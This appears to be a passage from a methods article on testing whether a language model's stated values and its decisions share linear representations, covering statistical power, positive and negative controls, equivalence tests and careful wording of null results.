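If c is +1 in every training example, no probe, however flexible, can learn that the code reverses when c is −1. The researcher therefore has to train the richer probe on examples from both contexts and test it on other kinds of decisions. If it succeeds only on the kinds of decisions it was trained on, this shows merely that the activations contain the choice, which they almost always do.

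*Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that if every attempted probe fails, this is strong but defeasible evidence that the information is absent. That is reasonable if the attempts include probes that would have detected each of the suggested codes, but ten linear probes at the same layer amount to little more than one attempt.

Lee and colleagues propose that researchers make the claim specific by naming the model, the location, the feature and the data, and by saying whether they are claiming that the model forms a linear representation or that it uses one. In the bonus example, the claim might be that between layers 25 and 35 of Gemma-3-27B, at the end of the prompt, one linear direction ranks both statements and bonus decisions by fairness with an AUC of at least 0.7. A well-powered experiment could refute that. If a defender then proposes layer 40, that is a new claim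 and must be tested on new decisions.

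## How much weight a failed transfer deserves

A failed transfer counts against a shared representation only to the extent that a shared representation would have passed the test. Researchers can put a number on this if they know two rates. The power π is the probability that the test passes when statements and decisions share a representation of the value. The false-pass rate f is the probability that it passes when they do not. If sharing and separation start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

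P(separate | failure) = (1 − f) / [(1 − f) + (1 − π)]

P(shared | success) = π / (π + f).

| Power | False-pass rate | Probability of separation after a failure | Probability of sharing after a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5% | 61% | 89% |
| 0.9 | 5% | 90% | 95% |
| 0.9 | 30% | 88% | 75% |

With a power of 0.4, a failure only raises the probability that the mechanisms are separate from 50% to 61%, because a shared representation would also fail the test 60% of the time. A success is much stronger evidence, since separate mechanisms rarely pass. This difference nearly disappears when the power is 0.9. If confounds let separate mechanisms pass 30% of the time at that higher power, a failure is more informative than a success.

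A failure multiplies the odds of separation by (1 − f)/(1 − π), and a success multiplies the odds of sharing by π/f. These factors apply whatever the starting odds. As long as shared systems pass more often than separate ones, a failure is stronger evidence than a success exactly when false passes are more common than misses (f > 1 − π). After a failure, a researcher who had been 80% confident in sharing would put the probability of separation at 28% if the power was 0.4, and at 70% if it was 0.9.

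A false-pass rate of 30% is plausible. Soto and Narasiwodeyar (2023), in *Improving the validity of neuroimaging decoding tests*, simulated brain scans in which completely separate groups of neurons encoded a stimulus in two contexts. A decoder trained in one context still passed the transfer test between about 30% and almost 100% of the time, depending on how differently the two groups were spread across the scanner's measurement points. Each point pools a huge number of neurons, which can make separate groups look alike. Probes on language models avoid this problem because they read activations directly, but a shared topic or a general tendency to approve can also produce false passes.

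Studies of probe transfer rarely measure the power of their tests, which can be zero. Reblitz-Richardson tested whether the six moral directions fall into the two groups of three that Moral Foundations Theory predicts. There are only ten such splits, so the smallest possible p-value was 0.10, and the test could not have reached the 5% level whatever the model had learned. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the test was underpowered. Because the failure was certain in advance, it is not evidence about whether the directions form those groups.

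### Partial sharing

The calculation assumes that a value is either fully shared or fully separate. Soto and Narasiwodeyar treat these as the ends of a continuum and expect most real cases to lie in between.

Suppose full sharing, partial sharing and separation are equally likely at first, and a probe would pass the test 90%, 40% and 5% of the time under each, respectively. After a failure, their probabilities are 6%, 36% and 58%. The failure almost eliminates full sharing but leaves partial sharing slightly more likely than before. After a success, the probabilities are 67%, 30% and 4%, so a success does little to distinguish full sharing from partial sharing.

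Soto and Narasiwodeyar recommend testing both whether the decoder beats chance in the new context and whether it does worse there than in the original one. The representation is probably similar in both contexts if the decoder beats chance with no significant drop, and probably different if it fails to beat chance and the drop is significant. The other two combinations are inconclusive.

Their preferred test for a drop compares the full distributions of the decoder's scores. For a value probe, comparing AUCs is better, because a uniform shift in the scores would otherwise count as a difference.

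### Estimating the two rates

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) runs a test on candidates already known to be genuine or meaningless. The share of genuine candidates that pass estimates the test's power, and the share of meaningless ones that pass estimates its false-pass rate.

One of the study's experiments fitted linear maps between the activations of different language models. A common criterion accepted a map if it reconstructed the second model's activations well or if the two sets of activations were similar overall. Overall similarity does not depend on the map, so the criterion accepted 12 of 20 meaningless maps. With a false-pass rate of 60%, a pass would raise the probability that a map is genuine from 50% to at most 63%. An intervention test changed the first model's activations, sent the change through the map and checked whether the second model's output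 changed in a matching way. It rejected every meaningless map and accepted the genuine one in all four configurations.

Passing four positive controls out of four is still compatible with a power as low as 47%, since 0.47⁴ is about 0.05. Researchers need 29 passes out of 29 to show with 95% confidence that the power is above 90%.

The simplest positive control is to plant a signal. A researcher can randomly assign one of two labels to each statement and decision prompt, then add a vector to the activations with one label and subtract it from those with the other. The statements and decision prompts now share a known feature, so the full procedure, including the choice of layer and token, should find it. Repeating this with many vectors at several strengths shows how strong a shared signal must be for the test to detect it reliably.

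Other areas of interpretability already use planted signals:

- *SharedSAE* (2026) planted 512 concepts in three synthetic models to test a method that builds one dictionary of features for several models. The method recovered the concepts as well as matching separate dictionaries did, and recovery collapsed in a control where the models shared nothing.
- *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) measured how steeply a loss grows along different directions and found an exponent of 2 everywhere. To show that the measurement could have given another answer, the researchers planted a direction with an exponent of 4, and it read 4.00.

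A planted vector is cleaner than a natural value, so a control that uses one may overstate the test's power. A more realistic control is a model trained to use one value in both contexts. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices according to randomly generated weights for different attributes. The weights the models then reported were correlated with the weights that guided their choices (0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini), while the original models' reports were almost unrelated to those weights. This doesn't prove that the reports and choices used the same encoding. Researchers outside OpenAI cannot probe these models, but they could repeat the training on an open one.

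When training adds only a single vector to a model, that vector is the shared cause of any resulting changes in what the model says and does. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that some fine-tuning essentially adds one constant vector to a model's activations, and that training such a vector directly has similar effects. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), a model that learned to make risky choices through a steering vector alone could still report that it was risk-seeking. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) extends the approach to insecure code and a word game.

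In Kocielnik and colleagues' study, the choice-based directions had little effect on self-reports, perhaps because they encoded the odds in each game. A trained vector, by contrast, has to make the model take risks across many problems.

A researcher who uses a constant vector as a positive control has to vary its sign or strength between prompts. Otherwise the vector raises every score by the same amount, which does not help a probe rank one case above another.

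Negative controls need more care than positive ones. If the researcher plants unrelated vectors in the two contexts and assigns labels at random, the separate signals will pass the transfer test at about the nominal 5% rate, because random labels also remove the confounds. The researcher can keep the confounds by using the real decision labels and testing probes trained on statements about unrelated matters, such as punctuality or taste in music. If 6 of 50 such probes predict fair decisions, the false-pass rate is about 12%. Random networks and shuffled labels test for other shortcuts. These controls take little compute, since *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that 20 random draws are enough for a p-value below 0.05.

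### How small a transfer the test can detect

The test's power depends on the size of the effect. With 30 fair and 30 unfair decisions, an AUC has to exceed about 0.62 to be significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level. A probe with a true AUC of 0.60 would exceed that threshold about 40% of the time, and one with a true AUC of 0.71 would exceed it about 90% of the time.

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest effect that a test would detect with a given probability, usually 80%. Here it is an AUC of about 0.68, and with 200 decisions of each kind it would be about 0.57. These figures assume that the decisions are independent, but ten wordings of the same scenario add much less information than ten different scenarios. Researchers should therefore resample whole scenarios when they estimate the uncertainty.

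Reporting the minimum detectable effect can change how readers interpret a null result. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) warns against treating its six control comparisons between versions of an AI agent as proof that the versions perform equally well. The observed differences were at most 2.63 percentage points, but the minimum detectable effects ranged from 17 to 23 points. The same problem has occurred in medicine, where *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) cites a 1978 review of 71 "negative" trials, only 6% of which had at least 90% power to detect a 25% improvement.

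Positive controls can work even when a study lacks the power to detect the effect it is looking for, because the control effect may be much larger. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026), a study of emotional responses to audio, found no effect in individual participants although its positive controls worked. A later calculation showed that 30 trials per person were too few to detect any plausible effect. The paper therefore recommends reporting power alongside positive controls.

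More data may not help. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, considered using more examples to repeat an experiment on what drives refusals in Llama-3.1-8B. A calculation from saved data showed that no feasible number would narrow the confidence interval enough, because the model was already refusing nearly every request in the test, so the experiment needed different requests.

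### Showing that transfer is small

An equivalence test can show that transfer is absent or small, which a non-significant result does not. The researcher chooses a margin δ and tests two hypotheses, that the AUC is at least 0.5 + δ and that it is at most 0.5 − δ. Rejecting both shows that the AUC is within δ of chance.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports the smallest margin the data support instead of fixing one in advance. At the 5% level, this is

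δ = |AUC − 0.5| + 1.645 × SE,

where SE is the standard error. Suppose the bonus probe has an AUC of 0.52. With 30 decisions of each kind, δ is about 0.14, so the true AUC could be as high as 0.64. With 200 of each kind, δ is about 0.07. In the earlier model of partial overlap with d = 3, an AUC of 0.57 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.08 between the statement and decision directions, and one of 0.64 to a cosine of about 0.17.

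Whether a margin is small enough depends on how much transfer the labels allow. In the earlier example, where even a perfect probe reaches only about 60% accuracy, ruling out accuracies above 65% would not show whether the model uses a shared representation for its stated values and its decisions.

With enough data, an effect can be significantly different from zero and still small enough to ignore. The introspection study used more than 11,000 paired trials, where almost any deviation from chance would be significant, so its researchers asked how large the deviation could be.

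Combining the two kinds of test gives three possible outcomes, as the guide to clinical trials explains. A result is positive if the ordinary test finds an effect, negative if the equivalence test shows that any effect is within a chosen margin of zero, and inconclusive if neither test succeeds. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) has examples of the last two from a sycophancy benchmark. In one experiment on Qwen3-4B, a suspected confound changed the results by 0.7 percentage points, and an equivalence test on 196 items confirmed that the effect was within 4.5 points of zero. Another experiment on the same model used fewer items and gave an estimate of −7.8 points. The paper reports that result as unresolved because the data could not rule out either a real effect or no effect.

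A Bayes factor uses a ratio of probabilities to express the same distinction, like the factors in the calculation above. *Spatiotemporal characterisation of information coding in the multiple demand network*, a brain-imaging study, counts a ratio above 3 in either direction as evidence and anything in between as insufficient. By this convention, a failed transfer is insufficient evidence if the test has a power of 0.4 and a false-pass rate of 5%, because the failure multiplies the odds of separation by only 1.6. With a power of 0.9 and the same false-pass rate, the factor is 9.5, which counts as evidence of separation.

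### Five checks after a failure

A researcher who has ruled out a misplaced threshold and a badly chosen layer or token can run five more checks, each of which can rule out a different explanation for the failed transfer.

1. Train a probe on the decisions, as an upper baseline. If it succeeds on new decisions, the problem lies in the transferred direction. *The Truth Was Never Gone* tested this with comparisons of two numbers, where a rule could reverse the correct answer. At layer 16, a probe trained under one rule scored 0.000 under the reversed rule, while a probe retrained under the reversed rule scored 1.000.

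2. Apply the decision probe to the statements. If it works, the contexts share a usable direction, and the statement probe may have failed because it learned a cue that decisions lack. If it also fails, that explanation becomes less likely, provided that the decision probe works on other kinds of decisions and has not learned a cue of its own.

Transfer that works only one way does not show that one context uses part of the other's representation. Van den Hurk and Op de Beeck (2019), in *Generalization asymmetry in multivariate cross-classification*, simulated two sets of brain data with identical patterns but different amounts of noise. Transfer from the noisy set to the clean one could be more than 10 percentage points better than the reverse. Suppose a value separates statements by 4 standard deviations and decisions by only 0.5, along the same direction. A probe trained on statements,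 with a cosine of 0.95 to that direction, would have an AUC of 0.63 on decisions. One trained on decisions, with a cosine of only 0.4, would have an AUC of 0.87 on statements.

3. Train one probe on both contexts. This removes the explanation that the statements were too narrow to reveal a direction that works in both. The probe can succeed by adding two separate directions, but that has a cost. If the directions are perpendicular and the probe weights them equally, it captures only 71% of the separation in each context. With d = 3, its AUC would be 0.93, compared with 0.98 for a single shared direction.

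4. Compare the directions with their own sampling noise. Two probes may point in different directions only because each had too few examples. The researcher can train probes on two separate halves of the statements and call the cosine between them ρ_S, then do the same for the decisions to get ρ_D. If the noise in each direction is unrelated, a statement direction and a decision direction have an average cosine of about

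   true cosine × √(ρ_S · ρ_D).

   With ρ_S = 0.8 and ρ_D = 0.2, even identical representations would give a cosine of only 0.4.

Comparing separate halves of the data is a stricter check than the resampling that Reblitz-Richardson used for the moral directions, because a resample reuses many of the same examples. The resampling check required an average cosine above 0.8 with the original direction, but for a difference-of-averages direction, pure noise in thousands of dimensions would already give about 0.71.

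5. Intervene on the directions. This tests whether the decisions depend on the statement direction even though it does not predict them. The researcher steers along both directions in both contexts and compares the effects with those of random directions of the same size.

Random directions can have large effects. An earlier experiment steered Llama-3.1-8B along a direction for harmfulness and flipped 23% of its replies between complying and refusing. When Reblitz-Richardson repeated the steering at two fixed strengths, the harmfulness direction flipped no replies, while random directions flipped up to 61% and 83% of the replies where the model was nearly undecided.

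The edit also has to be made at an early enough layer. In the same model, removing harmful content from the activations consistently affected refusal at layers 8, 12 and 14 but not at layer 16, by which point the answer was apparently already determined.

### A hypothetical set of results

Suppose a researcher tests the bonus probe on 200 fair and 200 unfair decisions, each from a different scenario. The model also rates the even split in each scenario, and its ratings correlate with its choices at 0.6, so a good probe should reach about 68% accuracy. But the bonus probe's AUC at layer 20 is 0.52, and an equivalence test places the true AUC within 0.07 of chance.

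The researcher plants 50 shared signals of about the expected strength, and the test detects 46, so its estimated power is 92%. Of 50 probes trained on unrelated statements, 6 pass, so the estimated false-pass rate is 12%. The failure therefore multiplies the odds of separation by 0.88/0.08 = 11, which raises a probability of 50% to 92%. If both rates were at the unfavourable ends of their 95% confidence intervals, the probability would rise to only about 80%.

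The five checks then give these results:

| Check | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Train on decisions | AUC of 0.90 on new bonus decisions and 0.81 on decisions about sharing out a tedious task | The choice is linearly readable, and the probe is not specific to bonuses |
| Transfer in reverse | AUC of 0.54 on statements | A cue found only in the statements is unlikely to explain the failure |
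| Train jointly | AUC of 0.81 on bonus decisions | Close to the 0.82 that two perpendicular directions would give, and below the 0.90 for a shared one |
| Compare directions | Cosine of 0.04, where identical representations would give 0.53 | Sampling noise does not explain the difference |
| Intervene | The statement direction changes endorsements but not choices; the decision direction changes choices but not endorsements | Neither output appears to depend on the other's direction |

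These results support separate linear encodings of stated and enacted fairness at layer 20. The checks share activations and labels, so one hidden flaw could affect several of them, and the researcher should not multiply the odds by a new factor for each check. The model may still have computed both encodings from the same information at an earlier layer.

The conclusion would change if the decision probe had an AUC of 0.85 on statements. A single direction would then predict both statements and decisions, and the original probe would most likely have learned something else. If the decision probe had an AUC of 0.53 on decisions, the researcher would have to stop there, because the remaining checks need a working decision probe.

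### Wording the claim

Published guidance recommends limiting claims from a null result to what the test could have detected. *Excess Separability* (2026) says that a failed linear probe shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at the chosen point. Reblitz-Richardson recommends stating the detection limit in the same sentence as the null result, and not reporting an absence if the positive control fails. In one test on OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, known moral directions overlapped with the moral subspace less than the highest-overlap random directions did, so low overlap could not show that another direction was unrelated to morality.

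Neuroscientists face the same ambiguity. *Decoding the neural mechanisms of human tool use* lists three possible reasons for chance-level decoding in a brain region: the region is not involved in the task, it is equally involved in both conditions, or its activity differs between them in a way the classifier cannot detect. The review *Multi-Voxel Decoding and the Topography of Maintained Information During Visual Working Memory* adds that the information may be laid out too unevenly to decode.

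*VERITAS* (2026), an AI system that tests hypotheses about medical images, sorts results into "supported", "refuted", "underpowered" and "invalid". Transfer results need a similar scale, with wording that becomes stronger only as the evidence does:

| Evidence | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| The positive control fails | "The test was not valid for this question." |
| Transfer is not significant and the power is unknown | "We did not detect transfer at layer 20." |
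| Transfer is not significant and the power is known | "We did not detect transfer. The test had 80% power to detect an AUC of 0.68." |
| An equivalence test succeeds | "The probe's AUC on these decisions is within 0.07 of chance." |
| The first four checks also favour separation | "At layer 20, the model encodes stated and enacted fairness along different linear directions." |
| Interventions also have separate effects | "Steering along the direction for stated fairness changes the model's endorsements but has no detectable effect on these decisions." |
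| The pattern holds across layers, kinds of edit and kinds of decision | "The model's statements and decisions about fairness appear to depend on largely separate mechanisms." |

The hypothetical results for the bonus probe support the wording about steering. The researcher intervened at only one layer and on only one kind of decision, which is too little to support the claim of largely separate mechanisms.
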